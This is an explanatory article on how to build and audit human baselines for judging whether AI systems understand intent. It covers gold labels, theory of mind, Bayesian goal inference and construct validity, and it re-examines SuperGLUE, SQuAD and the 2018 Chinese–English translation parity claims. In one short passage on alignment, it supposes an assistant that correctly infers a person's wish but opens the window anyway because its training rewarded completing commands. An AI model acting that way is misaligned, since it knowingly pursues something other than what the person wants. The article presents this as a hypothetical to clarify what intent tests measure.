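# How to build trustworthy human baselines for judging AI understanding of intent

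## What a human baseline is and what counts as understanding intent

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that an AI system also takes. Researchers use it to interpret the system's score. If people answer 80% of the questions correctly and the system answers 85%, its makers may say it performs at human level. The people who take the test represent a larger population, called the reference group, such as adult speakers of English or trained nurses.

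Baselines like this now support claims about intent inference, which means working out what someone means, wants or is trying to do from their words, actions and situation. "As well as a human" is a clear standard only once somebody has specified which humans, which questions they answer, and who decides which answers are right. The phrase sounds clear without these details because people infer intent all day, mostly without noticing.

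### Benchmarks, items and gold labels

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more sets of test data plus a metric (the rule that turns answers into a score), which a research community shares to compare AI models. Each question or task in the test data is an item, and the answer that earns credit is its gold label.

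In one item from Social IQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, Jan came over one night and searched the house, scared that there might be a robber in it. The question is why Jan did this. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure", and the gold label is "was afraid of criminals". In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, including Social IQA, and put them to 117 paid online crowdworkers. Participants rated every option on a sliding scale instead of picking one. For the Jan item, they report that most participants found all three options highly likely, yet an ordinary multiple-choice test would mark "be safe" as wrong.

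A test score needs a reference point. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions on videos of people interacting, covering what someone feels, what they need, and when to step in. The best of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scores 85.68%. One useful comparison is with a model that can't see the video. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, scores 64.04% from the wording of the questions alone and 76.54% with the full input, so a model can get much of its score on this test without watching the people. The other comparison is with human viewers. Without it, 85.68% could be well above or well below what an ordinary viewer would score.

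Having people answer the same questions can show that a model performs well below them. In *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, the strongest model scored 60.0% on a 40-question sample, while graduate researchers scored 82.5%. On the nine benchmarks that Ying and colleagues retested, people agreed with the gold labels only 69.7% of the time on average. A system scoring 70% would therefore be well behind people on the AGORA sample but about level with them on those nine benchmarks.

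### Four roles that people play in a test

A test involves item writers, labelers who decide which answers are gold, and test-takers, whose scores are the human baseline. A test of intent inference also involves a requester, the person whose intent everyone else is trying to work out. The term fits best when that person is asking for something, but it also covers the author of an ambiguous message.

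When the requester is a character in a made-up story, the item writer can decide what the character wanted. But the author of a real message had an actual intention, which neither the item writer nor the labeller can observe directly. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020), a study of comment threads on Facebook, surveyed the commenters themselves because outsiders' labels capture how a comment comes across, while only its author knows for certain what they intended.

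Sarcasm shows what happens when the roles are not kept separate. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and restate the message plainly, and a linguist removed tweets whose explanations made no sense. Three crowdworkers then judged each tweet in a test set of 459, and the researchers took the majority vote as the readers' verdict.

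| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

Here the people who wrote the tweets are both requesters and labellers, and the readers are test-takers. The readers missed 26 of 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 of the 111 tweets they took for sarcasm were sincere. If the benchmark had used the readers' majority vote as the gold label, as is more usual, the readers as a group would have scored 100%, because the answer key would have been their own answers. A program that reproduced their judgments would also have scored 100%, and its makers could have claimed that it detects sarcasm as well as people do. The writers would have been marked wrong on 76 of the 459 tweets, even though they knew what they had meant.

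Both versions use the same tweets and readers. The author-labelled version measures whether readers recover an author's intention, while the other measures whether a program agrees with readers. Both are reasonable things to measure, but only the first supports a claim about understanding the author.

Using the same readers to supply the gold labels and to serve as the human baseline can also hide a result that favours machines. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label the emotions in their own posts, then asked other people and five language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) to guess those labels. They scored the guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, readers who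 differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40. The study tested emotion rather than intent, and 0.40 is a poor score. But if the readers had supplied the gold labels, no model could have scored higher than them, however closely it matched the writers' own labels.

The other combinations cause more obvious problems. A test-taker who wrote an item already knows its answer. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise against using anyone from the research team as a test-taker, because team members have systematic biases about how the task should be done. *AGORA* followed a narrower rule. Its test-takers could not see the gold answers and never worked on items they had helped create, though they could have created others. After finishing, the same people reviewed all 40 questions with the reference reasoning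 and confirmed every gold answer, including those they had first got wrong. This order protects the human score, but it weakens the check on the gold answers because the checkers could see the reasoning behind each one.

### Three things called intent

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example. Two friends are in a room, one of them near a closed window, and the other says, "It's a bit hot in here." She is commenting on the temperature and also politely asking her friend to open the window. The first thing people call intent is what a speaker means by an utterance, which can go beyond the literal meaning of the words. Here, the speaker gets her request across only if her friend recognizes it.

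Suppose that she says nothing, gets up and walks towards the window. An onlooker can still work out what she is after, but must now infer her goal from the path she takes and the effort she makes. She isn't sending a message, and may not even know that anyone is watching. With AGENT, a benchmark of this sort, researchers can train a model on scenes where a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then test it on scenes where the figure goes through a hole in a barrier. The same principle applies in both sets of scenes: people avoid needless effort on the way to what they want.

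Or she tells a household assistant to open the window. She means exactly what the words say, but she wants the window open so that she'll be cooler, and if the air outside is hotter than the air inside, opening it will make things worse. She also wants things she would never think to mention, such as not letting the cat out. And a person can be visibly too hot and still want to be left alone. Hu and colleagues separate explicit requests from inferred needs, and both from a person's willingness to receive support.

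Each of these needs its own gold label. For the remark, the label is what she meant to convey. For the walk, it is where she was heading and why, and for the instruction, it is the outcome she would be content with. A system could understand every hint and still handle an instruction badly, for example by opening the window during a heatwave, so a human baseline for hints can't replace one for instructions.

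### Where theory of mind comes in

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and reason from them. The term dates from 1978, and psychologists have since devised dozens of tasks to study it. The best known is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, Anne moves it under the couch, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the table, since that's where Sally thinks the sandwich is.

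Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the ability as a mapping from observed actions *A* to the mental states *M* that caused them. On the classical account, people carry a rough theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and they run it backwards. The probabilistic version of this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(M \mid A) \propto P(A \mid M)\,P(M)$$

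On one account, people infer a mental state from an action by considering how likely that state was to produce the action and how likely the state was to begin with. Someone who walks to the window might want air or want to look at the street, and both explain the action equally well. In a stuffy room, wanting air is the more plausible explanation because it was more likely to begin with. Other accounts suggest that people simulate what they would do themselves, or read mental states directly from visible cues without a theory of how minds work.

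Working out the goal behind an action is the standard example of this inference. Its link to understanding indirect remarks is less settled. One family of models treats speech as a kind of action, in which the listener asks why the speaker chose these words over others. But Hu and colleagues report that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether understanding indirect meaning depends on theory of mind at all or is a separate ability. Success at understanding indirect remarks is therefore weak evidence of skill at attributing beliefs and desires in general.

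Understanding instructions depends on theory of mind. The friend who asks for the window to be opened presumably believes that it is cooler outside. An assistant that recognizes her belief is false can tell that doing what she asked won't get her what she wants. The Sally-Anne task also involves a false belief, but it makes the desire obvious (Sally wants her sandwich) and tests only whether someone can infer the belief. With a real instruction, the desire is the hard part to infer, so passing the Sally-Anne task shows little about whether an assistant understands intent.

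### Human-level and human-like

Hu and colleagues also distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computation. The phrase "has theory of mind" can mean either. A lookup table, for example, can give correct products without multiplying. They would prefer evaluations to test the computation. A human baseline compares answers, so it mainly provides evidence about behaviour.

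Ying and colleagues distinguish between human-level and human-like performance. A system is human-level on a task when it is at least as accurate as people, which in practice means scoring at least as well as a stated reference group on a stated measure. It is human-like when it makes errors similar to people's, shows similar uncertainty, and gives a similar spread of answers where people disagree.

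LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, outscored human participants on a test of faux pas without responding as humans do. In one of the stories that Strachan and colleagues used, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing that they are new. The key question is whether Lisa knew, and the correct answer to that question is no in every story of this type. LLaMA2-70B scored 100% in all but one of its 15 sessions. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, the model's advantage turned out to be illusory. It seems to have leaned towards saying that people don't know things, which was always correct on the original test.

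A system can also be human-like without being human-level. Suppose people score 80% on a test, and nearly all their mistakes come from taking ironic remarks literally. A system that scores 70% is below human level, but it is human-like if it takes the same remarks literally and is unsure where people are unsure. Another system that scores 90% but misses plain requests that no person would miss has a better score but is much less human-like.

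Bad gold labels widen the gap between a system's score and its agreement with people. In the social support benchmark that Ying and colleagues retested, where the task is to judge whether a comment is supportive, people's answers matched the gold label on 45% of trials. A system with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not.

Whether accuracy or human-likeness matters more depends on the use. When a requester had a definite wish, it makes sense to measure how often the system identifies it correctly, and there is little reason to copy human mistakes. Human-likeness matters more when there is no fixed answer, as with judgments of humour or of what is socially appropriate. It also has a practical benefit, according to Ying and colleagues, because people find it easier to predict and work with a system whose judgments resemble their own.

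### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. A system can fail at this by misreading what a person wants, or by reading it correctly and not acting on it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to open the window, not realizing that it is hotter outside. The assistant might take the request literally and open the window. Or it might correctly infer that she would rather be told about the heat, but open the window anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded completing commands. She can't tell these failures apart, because the room gets hotter either way. Better inference can fix the first but not the second, which requires changing what the system pursues. A human baseline for intent inference measures only how well a system reads intent, so a system could outperform every person in the reference group and still not be trustworthy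 enough to act on people's requests.

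## What a claim of human-level intent inference has to show

Suppose a company announces that its assistant understands intent at human level. Nobody could test that sentence as it stands. It might hold against strangers who read one line of text for a small fee, and fail against the requester's own colleagues. A version that someone could test would be longer and duller:

> We randomly sample 500 requests about files from those that one firm's staff make in a month. Requesters write down the outcome they want when they make the request. The assistant and the requester's colleagues see the same request text and list of files, and cannot ask questions. The assistant identifies the outcome the requester wanted at least as often as the average colleague does, or falls short by less than three percentage points.

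This version specifies which people, which kind of intent, what information, which standard of truth, which statistic, and how broadly the result is meant to apply. Any one of these can be wrong even if the rest are right.

### The parts of the claim

The human score that the assistant has to match depends on who takes the test. A colleague may know that this requester never throws anything away, which a crowdworker can't know. If the company replaced the colleagues with crowdworkers, the assistant could pass without having improved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, has developers state how many people took the human test, what qualified them and how they were recruited. Reports on tests of intent need the same details.

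The kind of intent is easy to get wrong because so many tests are labelled "theory of mind". *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts benchmarks by the mental state each one covers, separating the intention behind an action from the intention behind a message, and both from desires and beliefs. It classifies ToMi as covering only beliefs, and FANToM as covering beliefs and knowledge. By this classification, neither benchmark tests intent, so a high score on either would not prove that a company's assistant understands it.

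Scores depend on information as well as ability. If the assistant can open the files while the colleagues see one sentence, a gap between their scores may come entirely from the files. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers describe what resources people had and report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

The average colleague, the best colleague and the majority vote of ten colleagues are three different standards of comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify summarizing human performance with any statistic other than the mean or the one they used for the model. The three-point allowance in the example is the margin in a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one group is worse than another by less than an amount fixed in advance.

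Most overclaiming is about how far a result extends. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats any use of a test score as an argument with four inferences, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains them for practitioners. In the file example, scoring turns the assistant's choice into a mark. Generalization goes from these 500 requests to all the firm's file requests, and choosing the 500 at random supports that step. Extrapolation goes from the test to everyday work, and it could fail if staff phrase requests more carefully when they also have to write down what they want. Implications, the last inference, goes from the score to a decision, such as letting the assistant delete files without asking. Even when the first three inferences hold, a good score can still fail to justify that decision, because a wrong deletion may do far more harm than a wrong answer on a test.

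*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on this firm's file requests. A construct is an abstract quality, such as "understanding of intent", that one can measure only through indicators. In the paper's example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. The company needn't discard its file test for failing to show that a system "understands intent", because the test may still support a more modest claim.

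### Who decides what the requester meant

In one request from the file test, Priya writes, "Clean up this folder." She might want the assistant to delete duplicate files or reorganize everything into subfolders. There are four common ways to decide which answer to score as correct.

| Standard of truth | What settles the answer | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Item author's stipulation | Priya is fictional, and the author decides what she wanted | The test-taker finds the answer the author built into the story |
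| Labellers' consensus | Most readers take the words one way | The test-taker reads requests as most people do |
| Requester's own report | Priya says what she wanted | The test-taker recovers what requesters say they want |
| Normative model | A calculation gives each meaning a probability | The test-taker draws the conclusion the evidence warrants |

Stipulation works well when the story settles the question, but not every story does. Hu and colleagues discuss an item in which a hard drive holds audio files but is labeled "video files". A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and the intended answer is that she then expects audio. Yet the text also calls the label confusing, which may lead a reader to expect that somebody in the story will be confused. A person who answers "video" may have misjudged the engineer or may have picked up an unintended hint, but the answer is scored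 as wrong either way. Even flawless items of this kind concern invented people, whose wishes are as clear as the writer chooses to make them.

Consensus is the natural standard when the question is how a remark comes across. Where there is no fixed answer, as with humour, Ying and colleagues would judge systems against the full distribution of human answers. In their study, the benchmark labelled a comment defending the discussion of a woman's art "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 22. As with the sarcastic tweets, however, a system would get full marks for misreading Priya the way most readers do.

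The last of the four standards is Priya's own report, the only one that depends on the actual requester. One objection is that people misreport their intentions. Priya may forget what she had in mind, or give a more respectable reason than the real one. She may also not have decided what she wanted until she saw the result.

The criterion used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates this with a hypothetical researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The paper also describes how a better standard can grow out of a poor one. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly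 agreed with touch. The readings then proved more consistent than touch, and a theory of heat explained why the thermometer worked.

So Priya's report can be the starting standard and still be open to question. Researchers can collect it before she sees any result, then compare it with what she accepts, undoes or asks for next. Overruling her report takes some discipline, though, because a company that could overrule the requester whenever its assistant disagreed with her would never record a mistake.

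How much the objection matters depends on whether requesters misreport their intent randomly or systematically. Suppose a request has two possible meanings and requesters report the wrong one 10% of the time, at random. A system that always inferred the true meaning would then score 90%. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, and people who are right 80% of the time would score 74%. The system would still rank above the people, but the gap would shrink from ten points to eight. Random misreporting therefore makes it slightly easier for an inferior system to pass a test with a fixed margin, since a true shortfall of 3.5 points would be measured as 2.8. Systematic misreporting is worse. If people routinely give respectable reasons in place of their real ones, a system that has learned to predict the respectable reasons will outscore one that correctly infers the real ones.

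### Goal inference as planning in reverse

The normative model needs more explanation, because it also shows how high a score on the other standards could possibly go. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the idea that planning runs from a goal to actions: someone who wants to reach the door picks a short route to it. An observer works backwards with Bayes' rule, here applied to goals:

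$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person acts. The term before it is the likelihood, the chance that a person with that goal would act this way. Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihood by assuming that people usually choose the action that takes less effort. A parameter sets how reliably they do so. At the value that best fitted people's judgments in the first experiment, an action that adds one extra step is about one-seventh as likely as the shorter alternative.

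In that experiment, 16 people watched a dot, which they had to imagine as an alien with somewhere to go, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely. A dot heading for that goal would have taken the shortcut. The model also gave that goal a lower probability, since the detour has a low likelihood under it.

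The same rule applies to Priya's request if her words count as the action. Suppose that 60% of people in her position want duplicates deleted and 40% want the folder reorganized. Of those who want duplicates deleted, half would say "clean up this folder", and the rest would be more specific. Of those who want the folder reorganized, 30% would use the same words.

| Meaning | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the words |
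|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicates | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.71 |
| Reorganize | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29 |

The best guess from the words alone is "delete duplicates", which is right about 71% of the time. On a test of requests like this one, perfect inference would score 71%, so a human baseline of 70% would be close to the best possible score.

Statisticians call the unavoidable part of the error, here 29%, the Bayes error. With two possible answers, it is the average over all items of the less likely answer's probability. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) treat a model error below this level as a warning that the model may have overfitted to the test set. Small differences can be due to luck. On 100 requests like Priya's, someone who always picked the more likely answer would usually score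 between 63% and 80%, by chance alone, but a score of 95% would need an explanation. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data, the wording of the options may give them away, or the assumed probabilities may be wrong for these requesters.

A system can also beat 71% legitimately if it has more information. Suppose the assistant sees the list of files, and half of the names end in "copy". If such a list is four times as common among people who want duplicates deleted as among everyone else, the odds rise from 2.5:1 to 10:1, and the best guess is right 91% of the time on such folders. An assistant with the list would beat colleagues without it by 20 points there, even if both reasoned perfectly.

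People may also score below the ceiling without understanding Priya any less. Colleagues who believed exactly what the calculation implies, but chose "delete duplicates" 71% of the time and "reorganize" otherwise, would average 59%. A system with the same beliefs that always chose the likelier meaning would beat them by 12 percentage points.

Finding the ceiling on a real test is harder than doing the arithmetic, because the probabilities have to be estimated. One method that Ishida and colleagues use on images is to ask many labellers about each item and treat the split in their answers as the probability. For intent, this can fail badly. Ten sensible readers might all give "delete duplicates" as their best guess, which would imply a ceiling of 100% even if some people who made the same request wanted something else. To estimate the real probabilities, researchers need answers from many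 requesters who used similar words and said what they wanted.

The normative standard has the same weakness. Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed because actions alone don't determine the answer, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge. Experimenters can supply most of that knowledge in a maze with three marked goals, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a person might want done to a folder. A normative model can show that a guess was reasonable given certain assumptions, but the guess was still wrong if Priya wanted subfolders.

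### Whether the test measures intent inference at all

Even with a good standard of truth, a high score might come from some other ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. According to Cronbach and Meehl, it becomes an issue whenever researchers have no criterion that they accept as fully adequate. In their example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Researchers can report that correlation without further evidence, but they need more to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

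More evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. In their example, the test also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers. If the test measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and career aims, but it hardly does. No single correlation proves that the test measures anxiety, but only the anxiety explanation predicts the whole pattern.

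A system might score well on a test of intent by picking whichever option sounds most sensible rather than inferring intent. If so, it would still score well with the requester's words removed. This is worth checking because a model scored 64% on the video benchmark PsycheMME from the wording of the questions alone.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two requirements to AI benchmarks that follow Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is probably harder to show for language models. Newer models tend to improve at nearly everything, so scores on two tests of intent may rise together for reasons unrelated to intent. It would be more informative if the two tests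 correlated more strongly with each other than either did with a mathematics test.

Researchers who study intent have an advantage over those who study properties such as situational awareness, because requesters can say, however imperfectly, what they wanted. No validated standard exists for those other properties, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out comparison with one when it reviews the evidence on them.

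Benchmark builders often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity. A claim of human-level performance needs both a human baseline and a way to tell a real difference from noise, but only 32% of the papers compared their results with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

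Their advice includes measuring the components of an ability separately. They cite AgentBench, a benchmark of "agentic capabilities", as an example of a composite. To do well on it, a model has to both recognize intent and produce output in the right format, so a low overall score could come from a failure at either. They also recommend testing incidental skills on their own. In the file test, that would mean first checking whether the assistant can tell which files are duplicates. If it can't, it may fail the test even if it understands perfectly what Priya wants.

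### Matching answers or matching computation

Researchers can agree on all of a model's scores and still disagree about whether it "has" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues think these disputes persist largely because some researchers require a model to match people's behaviour, while others require it to match the computation behind that behaviour. A stricter standard also requires the shared computation to be a theory of how minds produce actions, run in reverse as in the maze model.

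This is why both sides have good evidence. Most positive findings come from models that answer standard questions as people do, while most negative findings come from altered questions meant to expose a different method. In a standard item, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and several models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the same models still answered "chocolate". The first result supports a match in behaviour on that item, and the second counts against a match in computation.

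There is a good case for judging intent inference by behaviour alone. Priya wants her folder cleaned up the way she had in mind, and doesn't care how the assistant worked that out. Cognitive scientists haven't settled how people infer mental states, so there is no agreed human method to require of an AI. Any test also has to start from something observable, as Hu and colleagues accept.

Hu and colleagues prefer to test computation mainly because nobody can test every situation in which people infer what others want. They give the analogy of a robot whose only rule is to raise an arm to its forehead when a red dot is in view. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a dot on its own forehead, but it would not recognize itself. The test may still be a good one for children. Developers can also "train away" a weakness by adding each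 published failure to a model's training data. The model's score then rises but its method stays the same, as with a lookup table that gains an entry after every mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing frozen models, preferably open ones, so that the test items can't change the model under test.

The maze experiments show that a crude method can closely match a better one. Baker and colleagues compared their planning models with a simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. The rule's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best planning model. The two made nearly the same predictions on most trials, but differed on a small set where the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well and its earlier path favoured one. On those trials, people remembered the detour around the gap and rated one goal almost twice as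 likely as the other, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

The disagreement is partly about how broadly a result should apply. Matching human behaviour on a random sample is enough to support the company's narrow claim about file requests at one firm. For a claim about requests unlike any in the test, it also matters how the system infers intent, because the last-move rule and the planning model agree only on easy cases. Researchers can look for cases where the two differ and test both people and systems on them.

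Researchers who alter test items do have to give the altered versions to people. An altered item is often more complicated, and a model that fails the transparent-bag question may have trouble with transparency rather than with Sam's beliefs. Psychologists distinguish performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability. Hu and colleagues note that when Strachan's team tried such alterations on human participants, the participants did worse too, although critics had assumed that people would find the changes trivial.

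## Audits of published baselines and their gold labels

Researchers have re-examined several well-known comparisons between people and machines, and the human scores have rarely held up well. Most of these comparisons date from 2018 to 2023, and their AI results are out of date because far stronger models have replaced the ones they tested. Their methods for measuring people are still worth studying, because better models don't correct a bad human score. Most of the comparisons test reading comprehension or translation rather than intent inference, but the same mistakes would be just as damaging in a test of intent.

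### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor to GLUE, a language benchmark on which models had passed the human score. The new benchmark has eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers should be able to do, plus two diagnostic sets. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the public leaderboard, and the best models outscored people on six of the ten tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined the methods behind the human scores on this benchmark of natural language understanding (NLU). Four of the tasks show how much those methods varied.

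| Task | Items people answered | How answers became a score | Hourly pay | People | Five top models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | All 166 questions | Majority vote of four | Undisclosed | 81.8 | 88.2–89.6 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four individuals | Not given | 80.0 | 77.1–77.7 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 92.6–96.0 |
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | Majority vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 90.5–92.4 |

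In MultiRC, the test-taker reads a paragraph and a question, then marks each of several candidate answers true or false. The score is an F1 out of 100, and the best model beat people by 7.8 points. In WiC, the test-taker decides whether a word has the same meaning in two short contexts. People beat the best model by 2.3 points on this task.

MultiRC's human score comes from a panel of four native speakers who voted on each answer, while WiC's is a typical individual score, from four people who scored between 79% and 82%. A panel's vote is usually more accurate than its average member, so WiC's human score would probably have been higher under MultiRC's method. SuperGLUE averages the human scores across tasks into a single figure, which therefore mixes individual and panel performance.

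Tedeschi and colleagues think the most glaring problem is that people and models answered different shares of the test questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, people answered 3% of the questions and models answered all of them. This is arguably less serious than it looks, because a random sample favours neither side on average. But it makes the human score imprecise. With only 100 questions, a score of 89 could easily be several points off, and the best model's lead was 3.4 points.

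Pay for human participants ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a task about news articles, to $23.75 on BoolQ and five other tests. The rate for MultiRC was undisclosed. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. This is a guess, and models also outscored people on BoolQ, where pay was at the highest rate.

Some of the choices favoured the humans. On the six best-paid tests, crowdworkers first practised on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median answered the real items. The human score on these tests therefore comes from a majority vote of five workers drawn from the better half of the applicants. Being "superhuman" on BoolQ meant scoring higher than that vote, but on a different and much larger set of questions.

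The two versions of SQuAD, a benchmark in which the test-taker highlights the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, scored people differently. For the first version, the researchers collected at least three people's answers to each question, then treated one as the human test-taker's answer and the rest as the gold labels. Someone who highlighted "in the spring of 1998" could lose the mark under exact matching if the others had highlighted "1998". For the second version, the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote as the human answer. The best systems led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The second version also added questions that have no answer, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between those leads comes from the scoring.

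### Answer keys that careful readers fail

Some of the gold labels were wrong. Nobody can get full marks on the following two MultiRC items by reading the text. In the first, the question is which factors change the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. In the second, the text is a news story about an art collector who died at 81, and the question is how old he was. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" correct and "81" incorrect.

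A trained model might still score higher than a person on items with doubtful gold labels. The leading SuperGLUE systems had trained on examples from the same benchmark, labelled by the same process. If the labellers had a consistent quirk, these systems could learn it and gain marks by copying it. The people tested had a short set of guidelines and some practice at best.

Tedeschi and colleagues find such a pattern in CommitmentBank, the SuperGLUE task closest to intent inference. They observe that the gold label is usually "true" when the statement to be judged appears word for word in the text, and "false" when it follows a phrase like "don't think". A model could learn this rule without understanding the speaker. In one item, for example, a speaker says, "I don't think they should abolish it", and the test-taker has to judge the statement "they should abolish it" from this remark. The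 gold label is "false".

They also argue, less convincingly, that the label itself is wrong, because not believing something doesn't make it untrue. According to Wang and colleagues, CommitmentBank's annotations record how far the writer seems committed to the truth of the clause. A person who says "I don't think they should abolish it" normally means they shouldn't, so the label is a reasonable account of what the speaker meant, even though it doesn't follow logically. Auditors can also misjudge a label, especially when they and the labellers are answering different questions.

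An earlier study of GLUE by Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman, which Tedeschi and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that bad labels favour machines. When Nangia and Bowman looked only at items on which all five human annotators agreed, people's standing relative to the systems improved by more than three points on average. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, since choosing items on which people agree is likely to raise the human score. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these clear items than on the full test, which the selection doesn't obviously explain. The systems seem to have scored points on the unclear items by some means other than reading them well.

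The team ran a small check at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, where they gave 25 participants six WiC items. In one, participants had to decide whether "picture" means the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world". The answer in the key is no, but 18 of the 25 answered yes. The majority answer differed from the key on three of the six items, and only 52% of all answers matched the key, about the rate expected from guessing. Three of the six items also appear in the team's list of doubtful examples, so the check can't show how common such items are. It does show that language specialists disagree about the answers to some WiC items.

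The paper finds no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, but adds that without a properly designed comparison, nobody could claim that they were not.

### The 2018 dispute over translation

In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) compared the system's output with translations that the company had commissioned. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings, and found no such difference.

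The translators are the test-takers in this study, and the crowdworkers are the graders. The study followed best practice at the time, and the team published its data. But its definition of parity was weak, because a study with too few graders or inattentive ones can fail to find a difference that exists. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem.

Two groups re-ran the comparison within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators as graders. Each grader saw the human and the machine translation side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The items were either isolated sentences or whole news articles. One set of graders judged accuracy against the Chinese, while another judged fluency from the English alone.

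Graders preferred the human translation for fluency whether they saw isolated sentences or whole articles. For accuracy, graders who saw isolated sentences chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human translation significantly more often, by 52% to 37%. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article can see that they are inconsistent.

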